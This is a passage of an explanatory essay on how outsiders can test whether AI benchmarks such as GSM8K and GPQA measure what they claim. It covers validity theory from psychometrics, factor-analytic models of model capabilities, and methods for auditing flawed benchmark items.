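# How independent evaluators can verify that AI evaluations measure what they claim

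## What does it mean for an AI test to be valid, and what must an outsider show?

An AI evaluation is any procedure that tests an AI system and reports a result, which someone then uses to support a claim about the system. The claim may concern an ability (the model can solve school mathematics), a danger (the model could help an attacker break into a network) or a safeguard (the model refuses to help). Laws have begun to rely on such results. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) says the technical means of meeting this duty comprehensively and reliably remain unclear.

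A validation study examines the test itself to determine whether the reported result supports the claim. Some test makers run such studies on their own work. An independent evaluator is a person or organization that built neither the system nor the test and gains nothing from a particular result.

### GSM8K as an example

GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Each problem in GSM8K is one item. An item might ask how many loaves a baker sells in a day if she sells 12 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. Software called the harness gives the model the question and any tools the tester allows, then passes the reply to the scorer, which compares the final answer with the stored one, here 18. The model's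 score is the share of items it gets right.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon, which psychologists call the construct, is the ability or property the test's maker wants to measure, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is exact match with the stored answer. The claim is whatever the makers or later readers conclude from the score.

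Errors can arise between any two of these. The GSM8K paper attributes the test's difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer may mean that the model misread the question. Bean and colleagues suggest having annotators rate how much of each skill every problem demands. A model can also reason correctly about the loaves and then add wrongly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but a laboratory that runs the same model without one may get a different score purely because of the set-up. Bean and colleagues also suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scorer would then evaluate.

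They call GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, though they think contamination (exposure of a model in training to test items or their answers) has probably raised scores over the years. They are more doubtful when people interpret the scores as measuring "logical reasoning" rather than performance on "math problems". Psychologists also count judging syllogisms and planning a search over many steps as reasoning, and GSM8K has no items of those kinds. A model with a high score may be good at them too, but the score is not evidence of that unless someone shows that the abilities are correlated. An honestly obtained score can therefore support one claim well and a closely related claim hardly at all.

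### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim someone draws from the score. Researchers often confuse the two, according to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), although reliability is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity. Suppose a harness always takes the first number in a model's reply as the answer, instead of the last. It will mark the baker problem wrong with perfect reliability, however well the model reasons.

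Psychologists have names for the different sorts of evidence that bear on validity, and AI researchers have borrowed them.

A test has content validity if its items represent the whole range of what it claims to cover. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on them cannot predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

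Convergent validity means that scores agree with scores on other tests of the same or a closely related ability. Two benchmarks that test whether a model can continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 should rank models in much the same order, even if different teams wrote them. Discriminant validity means that scores do not correlate with abilities the test should leave out. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning benchmark whose scores should be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

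A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test, which psychologists call the criterion. If a firm picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, somebody has to check that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

Internal and external validity are broader terms from the design of experiments. Reuel and colleagues call an evaluation internally valid if it accurately measures what it is meant to measure within its own setting. GSM8K would not be internally valid for a model that loses marks for writing "eighteen" in letters. External validity is how well the result carries over to other settings, for instance from tidy textbook problems to a customer's muddled question about a bill. Freiesleben notes that machine-learning researchers also use "external validity" to mean agreement between two independently built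 benchmarks, for which the older psychological term is concurrent validity.

### The dispute over what validity is

These terms name kinds of evidence. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what that evidence is supposed to establish, and the answer affects how much work an outsider has to do.

The modern discussion starts with Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that set out what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Testers can correlate scores with an outcome that everyone accepts as the standard, or sample items from a defined universe that everyone accepts. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for qualities such as anxiety and intelligence, which have neither.

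Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety must be defended against other explanations, since X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore gathers more evidence and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A test of ambition should correlate with class and vocational aims, so the ambition explanation becomes hard to defend. This argument depends on a stated theory of how anxiety relates to other traits and to behaviour, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

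Cronbach and Meehl consider it a little naive to ask whether a test is valid, because one test may support some inferences and not others. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", they write. Validity also comes in degrees, and an investigator can sometimes put bounds on it. The share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36 per cent, so the true figure would lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

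Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, both specialists in educational testing, went further in the same direction. According to Freiesleben, they held that validity depends on whether the evidence supports how people interpret and use a score, and Messick also counted the ethical consequences of that use. On this view, a reasoning score could be valid for ranking research models but not for deciding which one may advise patients.

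Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, reject this view entirely. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition doesn't mention evidence, interpretation or use, so a test could be valid without anyone having shown it, or invalid despite many supporting correlations. They conclude that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, instead of concentrating on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

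What an outsider must show depends on the view of validity. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the evaluator needs a published statement of what the construct is and how it relates to others, plus scores from many models on many tests to check whether the predicted pattern appears. They insist that the evidence be public so that other scientists can criticise it, and that for anyone who wants to use a test "the burden of proof is on the test". Messick and Kane would add that the evaluator must know what decision the score will inform and check each step from score to decision. On Borsboom's view, the evaluator must show that the ability produces the score, either by changing the ability and checking whether the score changes, or by tracing the mechanism inside the model. Either method usually requires much deeper access to the model.

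Freiesleben argues that the Cronbach and Meehl view is the most usable of the three for language models. He doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Research into models' internals has found mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing the Golden Gate Bridge or doing addition, but very little for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". He replies that if a causal structure does exist, it will produce systematic correlations, so a test that fails to show them is suspect on either view. He also points out that running another benchmark on the same model is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests.

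That reply makes correlation a sensible first check, but correlation is not enough for safety claims. A pattern of correlations across fifty models shows that a benchmark sorts models roughly as it should. A regulator usually wants to know something about one model, such as that it cannot plan an attack on a power grid, and a test can sort fifty models well and still be wrong about the fifty-first. Borsboom's demand for a causal link is closer to what the regulator needs, though few outsiders can currently meet it.

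### Three things an outsider can verify

When people say an evaluation has been "independently verified", they may mean that the number was produced as reported, that it supports the claim, or that it still supports the claim for the system now in use.

Suppose a developer announces that its model scores 95 per cent on GSM8K, and an outsider reruns the test with the same model, items and harness and gets the same score. This shows that the developer reported the score honestly and that the measurement is repeatable. But the second run used the same items, calculator and scoring rule, so it repeated any fault they contain. If the model memorised the answers in training, it would score well both times. Reproducing the score therefore cannot show that it measures what the developer claims. To show that, the outsider has to change something that the rerun kept fixed, perhaps by writing new problems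 of the same type or rewording the old ones. Bean and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly when researchers tried a fresh set of similar questions.

A developer may also misreport its result on a benchmark that is an excellent measure of school mathematics, and no one could detect that by studying the benchmark.

In their catalogue of technical problems in AI governance, Reuel and colleagues make a related distinction between "assessment", the ability to evaluate systems, and "verification", the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about them. An auditor could have cryptographic proof that a developer ran a certain test on a certain model and still not know whether the test is any good.

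Validity depends partly on who takes the test. Psychologists have validated intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales on people, but Freiesleben points out that a language model may have read the questions in training, in which case the test measures memory. Each new model is a new test-taker, so evidence of validity from earlier models may not apply to it. A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. The survey stresses that saturation depends on which models are compared and under what protocol, and that it does not prove a benchmark invalid. Saturation does weaken the inference from a small gap in scores to a real gap in ability, even if nobody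 has changed the test items. Cronbach and Meehl's rule is that any new way of scoring or interpreting an old test must be validated on fresh data.

### How often benchmark makers show validity

Bean and colleagues measured how much of this work benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522. Human readers kept 445, each of which presented a benchmark. A team of 29 expert reviewers then answered a long list of questions about each article.

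| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% of articles |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions |
| The article offers evidence for construct validity | 53.4% of articles |
| The article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of articles |

The last figure is perhaps the most damaging because it concerns reliability, which a test needs before anything else. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance.

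Half of the articles offered evidence of validity, but the reviewers counted quite modest arguments, such as a suggestion that a design captures users' intentions better than earlier ones. The evidence came from the benchmarks' makers, so the figure doesn't show how often an outsider has checked. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2 per cent of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the counts in their appendix show that only 23 did so. The 31.2 per cent consists mostly of benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves (119).

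Unexpectedly, the appendix shows that reviewers judged an article's claims to be within the scope of its own definition 435 times and outside it only 18 times. So articles seldom claim more than their definitions allow. Instead, the definitions themselves seem too loose. If nobody agrees on what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" covers, a very wide range of claims will count as consistent with it.

The review has weaknesses of its own. It reports that two reviewers independently read each of 46 articles and that their agreement averaged 0.524, a moderate level on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was far lower on some of the questions behind the headline figures. On whether an article defines its phenomenon, the reviewers gave the same answer 53.7 per cent of the time. Random answers to a question with two options would match 50 per cent of the time,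 so the figure corrected for chance is only 0.073. The corrected figure is 0.317 for contested definitions and 0.305 for evidence of validity. The 78.2 per cent in particular is therefore a rough estimate, and the review gives no agreement figure for the 16.0 per cent. The sample includes nothing newer than 2024 and excludes tests that companies release without peer review, including many that developers use to support claims about danger.

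Psychologists, like AI researchers, often fail to meet this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of his colleagues follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### Does a result reflect the model or the method?

Reuel and colleagues list the validity of evaluations among the field's open problems. They write that it is hard to be confident that a result reflects properties of the model rather than of the evaluation method. Because the model and the method are both uncertain, an evaluator who gets a surprising result does not know which one explains it.

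When a model does not show a dangerous skill in a test, the result is especially hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have used the wrong prompts or given it too few tools. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and there is no obvious point at which it is complete. Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour can give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour.

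Cronbach and Meehl faced the same difficulty with tests of people. When a prediction about a test fails, they say, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed, and the failure alone does not show which. Their remedy is to establish either the test or the theory more firmly before deciding which to revise. For GSM8K, an evaluator can easily check the method by running the same model with and without the calculator, because any consistent difference comes from the method. For something like deception, the evaluator has to start with a model whose properties are known. Reuel and colleagues suggest building small models that have a known property by construction and checking whether the test detects it, though they concede that this would probably not help with properties that only the most capable models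 exhibit.

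## What evidence shows that a test measures the ability it names?

An evaluator can start checking a claim before running anything by writing a validity argument, a practice Kane developed for educational tests. The evaluator states the claim, lists every inference between the score and the claim, and names the evidence each inference needs. The evaluator should also write down in advance what result would refute each inference, because otherwise almost any result can pass as support.

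In their announcements, developers tend to infer an ability directly from a score. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel describes how Anthropic, when launching Claude Opus 4.5, offered a score of 87 per cent on the benchmark GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". Other developers do the same, she says. Experts wrote GPQA's multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make them too hard for clever people from other fields to answer with a search engine. According to the makers' figures, quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, experts got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after a conservative allowance for their mistakes, and the non-experts got 34 per cent.

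### Two claims about GPQA

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking exactly what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the paper behind the brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues refine this comparison by asking whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They also ask whether the test measured the thing claimed and, if not, whether the score directly predicts that thing or does so only through a construct.

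A model that solves Olympiad problems will probably solve textbook algebra too, since the problems share techniques. The claim that it has reached expert mathematical reasoning goes much further beyond what was tested, and Salaudeen and colleagues hold that the further a claim goes, the more evidence it needs.

A high GPQA score might be used to claim that a model answers graduate-level science questions, or that it reasons like a graduate scientist. A validity argument for the first claim might require the evidence in the first three rows, while the second might require all five.

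| Inference | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| From one run to the model's accuracy on GPQA | Repeated runs and a correct answer key | The score jumps about between runs, or the key is wrong |
| From GPQA's items to graduate science questions in general | A map of the subjects, with items from every part | Accuracy falls on topics that GPQA leaves out |
| From multiple choice to other ways of asking | The same questions without answer options | Accuracy collapses without the options |
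| From right answers to scientific reasoning | Close agreement with other reasoning tests, weaker agreement with tests of recall | Scores follow recall tests as closely as reasoning tests |
| From scientific reasoning to reasoning like a graduate scientist | Results on other work that graduates do, such as designing experiments | High scorers design no better experiments than low scorers |

Salaudeen and colleagues assessed claims like these using only the evidence in the GPQA paper. They count the expert authorship of the items and the large gap between expert and non-expert scores as evidence that GPQA measures the ability to answer multiple-choice science questions. They worry that it may over-represent some subfields and miss others, and they note that nobody had compared it with other multiple-choice science tests. For the broader claim that GPQA measures the ability to answer scientific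 questions of every kind, they also want to see whether its scores correlate with scores on real graduate exams.

The evidence for the reasoning claim is much weaker. They found no correlations between GPQA and other explicit tests of reasoning, and nothing that separated scientific reasoning from specialised knowledge or memorisation. The makers' comparison with people who could use Google partly addresses this, although the time limit on those people added a difficulty unrelated to reasoning.

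The gap between expert and non-expert scores shows that people need training to answer the questions. It is weaker evidence about models than it seems, because a language model has been trained on far more text than any graduate student has read and might match the experts' scores by recall.

The framework has no fixed standard for how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues grade each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and describe the grades as subjective, so two careful evaluators could grade the same evidence differently. The table's right-hand column matters because evaluators are much less likely to disagree about specific results, such as whether accuracy fell sharply without the answer options.

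### Does the test cover the subject?

Content evidence concerns how well GPQA's items represent graduate science as a whole. The evaluator first lists the field's topics and kinds of task and gives each a weight. The list and weights should come from a source other than the test, perhaps syllabuses and qualifying exams at several universities. A test maker then chooses items for each category in proportion to its weight. An outsider checking an existing test sorts its items into the categories and looks for any that are empty.

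Subject experts judge whether each item is relevant to the ability the test names. They should not know who wrote an item or how models scored on it, and the items should include decoys from unrelated tests. If the experts rate the decoys as highly as the real items, their ratings are weak evidence of relevance. These precautions are needed because a test nearly always looks convincing to the people who made it. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Charles Mosier, who wrote in 1947 that judging a test by its appearance is "gratifying to the ego of the unwary test constructor". They also point to Charles Lawshe's content validity ratio as a measure of the experts' agreement. If n of N experts call an item essential, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). It is 0.6 when eight of ten experts call the item essential, and 0 when only five do.

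A hospital or a software firm usually has its own use in mind, and no benchmark matches it exactly. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that finds benchmark questions for a given use. Someone types a description such as "write a function in Go", and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes three sample questions in different formats. The tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for those closest in meaning to the samples, and GPT-5 mini then removes obviously unrelated results. The whole search takes about five seconds.

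Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and varied one detail of each in six ways. They then searched a collection of test items for each version and measured the share of results that were fully relevant. For writing a function, the share was 0.867 in Python, 0.741 in C++, 0.346 in JavaScript and 0.100 in Go. The search should have found Go items if there were many, so the low share suggests that they are scarce. A plain keyword search showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the search method caused it. A model's "programming" score may therefore largely measure its ability in Python.

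These shares depend on GPT-5 mini's judgement of what is relevant. To check it, Diddee and colleagues collected 4,260 ratings from ten people who work in language processing. On broad topics, the people's average rating was 0.96 and the model's was 0.92, but on uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the people's average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. The people also agreed poorly with each other, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.10 and 0.29, mostly because they split between "relevant" and "partially relevant". The figures for programming languages depend on that distinction. The gap between Python and Go is large enough to hold despite this disagreement, but the gap between JavaScript (0.346) and Java (0.286) may not be.

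### Do the right tests agree?

A test can cover its subject perfectly and still reward something else. Convergent and discriminant evidence can reveal this. The classic way to collect it, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in a 1959 paper, is to measure at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

The table below does this for scientific reasoning and factual recall, using one multiple-choice test and one written test of each. The numbers are invented. Each correlation is calculated across the same set of models.

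| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | If the tests measure ability | If the tests measure format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (written) | Ability | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Recall (choice) and recall (written) | Ability | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (choice) and recall (choice) | Format | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (written) and recall (written) | Format | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (choice) and recall (written) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
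| Reasoning (written) and recall (choice) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the multiple-choice reasoning test agrees closely with the multiple-choice recall test (0.80) but only weakly with the other reasoning test (0.35). Scores here differ mostly because of skill with the format. Perhaps some models are good at eliminating silly options, or at giving the letter in the form that the scorer expects. Someone who had only the two multiple-choice tests might conclude that reasoning and recall are nearly the same ability.

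To check whether GPQA measures reasoning, an outside evaluator would need to run a few dozen models on GPQA, a written reasoning test and a multiple-choice recall test. If GPQA scores correlated more strongly with the recall scores than with the reasoning scores, that would cast doubt on the developer's description of GPQA as "graduate level reasoning."

Two tests can have a low correlation even when they measure the same ability. Random error reduces the observed correlation to the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.7, two tests of exactly the same ability will correlate at only 0.7. The correlation also shrinks when every model scores near the top.

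Real benchmarks disagree in this way. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hindu knowledge, then on related items that mostly asked models to continue a passage. Some of the best models in the first ranking were almost at the bottom of the second. Diddee and colleagues attribute this to the change in format and scoring. But one of the passages they show is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, so it matches the topic but barely tests knowledge of the religion. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from retrieving items that don't test the same knowledge.

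### Factor models

Four tests give six correlations, which anyone can read in a table. Nineteen tests give 171. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would account for all of them. For one language model, it assumes

x = Lf + e

where x lists the model's scores on p tests, f lists its levels on k hidden abilities, and e holds the errors peculiar to each test. L is a table of p rows and k columns whose entries, called loadings, say how strongly each ability affects each test. A made-up row for GPQA might read: score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.8 × recall + error. Statisticians call the hidden abilities latent variables or factors, because nobody observes them directly.

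The software can estimate L because the equation implies how strongly the tests should correlate. If one factor drives two standardised tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and their errors are unrelated, the tests should correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, the model implies a covariance matrix Σ = LΦLᵀ + Ψ, where Φ holds the covariances among the factors and Ψ those among the errors. The software searches for the loadings that bring Σ closest to the covariances in the real data. It would be evidence of validity if two reasoning tests both loaded on the same factor and a recall test loaded on it much less.

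Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero, according to a theory, and then checks whether the restricted model still fits the data.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes earlier attempts to apply factor analysis to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) used exploratory factor analysis on 29 models and found factors that they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors fit the data poorly, and the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit a structure from theories of human intelligence to data from 591 models and couldn't. They settled on a structure dominated by one general factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability" and which accounted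 for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

Computer scientists approached the problem through scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size or to the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues (2024) predict a benchmark score as σ(βᵀs + α), where s is a short list of capability levels, β and α are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They call this an observational scaling law. They extract s from existing benchmark scores by principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but has no error term, so quirks in a benchmark's wording become part of the estimated capabilities.

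### The structured capabilities model

Kearns, who also co-wrote *Measuring what Matters*, suspected that both methods were rediscovering model size. His Oxford master's thesis combines them in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores with some error:

f = w log n + u

x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), w is how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part that size doesn't explain. The transformed score is x′ = β + (1/α) log[(x − c)/(1 − x)], where c is the score expected from guessing and α and β describe a subtask's steepness and difficulty. Raw scores usually rise with size along an S-shaped curve, which the transformation straightens.

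The data come from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face. Kearns dropped 181 models with missing results, leaving 4,395 models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He used their scores on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from parsing logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he controlled for model size.

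Kearns fitted five factors in four versions of the model, with and without size, and on raw and transformed scores. On raw scores without size, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, and that size also best explains Ilić and Gignac's general ability.

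But the comparison changes two things at once, because the structured model adds a size term and also uses transformed scores. When Kearns fitted the transformed scores without the size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The large factor had already split without the size term, so the transformation, rather than the control for size, seems to have caused the split.

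The measures of fit are mixed as well. These are the two versions on transformed scores:

| Measure | Without size | Structured capabilities model |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.9836 | 0.9782 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

CFI, RMSEA and SRMR measure how well a statistical model reproduces the observed relationships, and all three are slightly better for the version without size. AIC and BIC measure how likely a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Both are better for the structured model, because knowing an AI model's size clearly helps to predict its scores. But the structured model also assumes that size affects the 19 subtasks only through the five abilities, and its worse CFI, RMSEA and SRMR suggest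 that this is not quite true.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time and estimating every AI model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the hidden subtask and predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

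Kearns reports that this advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing the errors by subtask suits the design better, but on his published errors this gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. A single subtask, on working out when events happened, accounts for about 70 per cent of the total gap. Every hidden subtask also came from the same benchmark and used the same multiple-choice format, so a factor for skill at multiple choice would have helped predict results on all of them.

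The thesis gives outsiders a method they can run on public data and good reason to take size into account, but it doesn't establish that the factors are the abilities Kearns thinks they are.

### What correlations cannot settle

The sample of four thousand models is part of the problem, because many public models are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, largely to remove near-duplicates. Kearns kept every model with complete results. If one popular family was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, the two scores would rise together across hundreds of its descendants, even if the abilities are unrelated. Kearns also notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. An evaluator can keep one model from each family or check whether a correlation also holds within families, but either approach leaves far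 fewer independent cases.

Size raises a deeper problem, because larger models do better at almost everything. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how far two tests agree among models of equal size:

r(ab·s) = (r(ab) − r(as)r(bs)) / √[(1 − r(as)²)(1 − r(bs)²)]

Suppose two tests correlate 0.64 with each other and 0.60 each with model size. Controlling for size, the partial correlation between the tests is (0.64 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.44. This remaining correlation may still reflect other common causes, such as better training data.

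Controlling for size can also remove too much. If larger models reason better because they are larger, then size is the cause of the ability and not a rival explanation for the scores. Subtracting its effect removes part of what the test was supposed to measure. For the same reason, a factor that correlates strongly with size could be a real general ability that grows with size. Kearns's data don't show whether the factor is such an ability or an illusion.

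Correlations also can't establish which ability a factor represents. In the equation x = Lf + e, replacing L with LM and f with M⁻¹f, for any invertible k-by-k matrix M, leaves the product unchanged, so the new factors fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. Software picks one solution by a convention, usually one that makes the loadings easy to read, and a person then names the factors based on those loadings. Kearns's third factor loads on keeping track of shuffled objects and of sequences of events. He describes it as multi-step reasoning and state-tracking, but it might equally be the ability to use a long prompt.

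Freiesleben would use Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network to justify calling a factor "reasoning", by checking that it behaves as a theory of reasoning predicts. This is reasonable but requires such a theory, and Freiesleben concedes that building the network for reasoning is the main challenge. Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit network for AI constructs is still missing. Confirmatory factor analysis at least requires researchers to specify a structure before they see the result. Ilić and Gignac specified one based on a theory of human abilities, and it failed, so abilities in language models may not divide up the way human abilities do.

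The better reply is to run the experiment that Borsboom's view calls for, which is to change the ability and check whether the score changes with it. If GPQA measures reasoning and not recall, damaging a model's memory for chemistry facts should lower its score on a recall test much more than its score on GPQA. Kearns, who makes no causal claims for his own model, suggests that future studies alter the circuits inside an AI model that researchers have linked to an ability. But an intervention aimed at one ability may well affect others.

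An outsider without access to the model's internals can run a cruder experiment through a chat interface. For each GPQA question, an expert writes a short sheet of the facts the answer depends on, but not the reasoning that connects them. The model takes the test without the sheets, with them, and with irrelevant sheets of the same length, which show whether extra text alone changes the score. If the relevant sheets raise a model's score from 60 per cent to 90, missing knowledge was limiting its score, and models' scores on the original test may differ because of what they remember. If the score hardly changes, missing facts were probably not the obstacle.

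## Are the questions, the scoring and the running of the test sound?

GPQA scores have to be right before anyone compares them with other evidence. The answer key may contain a mistake, the scorer may mark a good answer wrong, or the tester may run the model in a way that limits its performance. Chance also affects the score. An outsider can check most of this without seeing inside the model, and these checks regularly find errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites estimates that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong, and that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, contain errors.

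### How to audit the items

An auditor who wants an error rate for a whole benchmark could work like this:

1. Decide what counts as a flaw, then draw a random sample of items.
2. Have at least two experts solve each item without seeing the key or any model's answer, and note anything ambiguous or missing.
3. Compare their answers with the key.
4. Where they differ, give the competing answers to another expert, without saying which is the key, to decide whether the key, the question or the solver is at fault.
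5. Publish the error rate with its interval, and the verdict on every item.

The experts work without seeing the answer key because someone who reads it first will often find a way to agree with it. If they find 12 flawed items in a sample of 200, the estimated flaw rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.5 to 10.2 per cent by Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. Even if they found no flaws in the 200, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent.

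Coding tasks need a different kind of blind solving. The model usually reads a description of a bug or feature in a real software project and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. Many patches can be correct, so the auditor needs a programmer who hasn't seen the original fix to write their own patch, and then checks whether it passes the tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* on tasks whose instructions they had repaired, and released a repair only if the second programmer's patch passed. The work is slow. Reviewing 200 suspect tasks took 23 engineers 404 hours.

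Checking a test also takes people who know the subject. For example, OpenZeppelin, a firm that reviews the security of blockchain programs, has audited EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in such programs.

### Which items to check first

Nobody can spend two hours checking each of MMLU's 14,000 questions. But leaderboards often hold answers from dozens of models, which can often reveal a faulty question. If the answer key lists 40 and the right answer is 42, models that are better at arithmetic are more likely to be marked wrong. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is therefore worth checking.

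*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a model with one average score, which assumes that a single ability θ explains the model's results. The chance of getting item j right is then σ(θ − zⱼ), where zⱼ is the item's difficulty and σ is again an S-shaped curve. A higher θ raises the chance of success on each item, so any two items should correlate positively across models. Truong and colleagues average each item's correlations with all the others and send the items with the lowest averages to an expert.

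They tried this on nine benchmarks, using between 40 and 91 models for each, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84 per cent) had real flaws. The experts knew the items had been flagged as suspect, which may have made them more likely to find fault. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the method led an expert to 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

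If a benchmark mixes two abilities, a good item for one may correlate negatively with items for the other, so a negative correlation does not prove that an item is flawed. The method also requires many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a more flexible curve to the answers of 114 models on 19,164 items:

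P(correct) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

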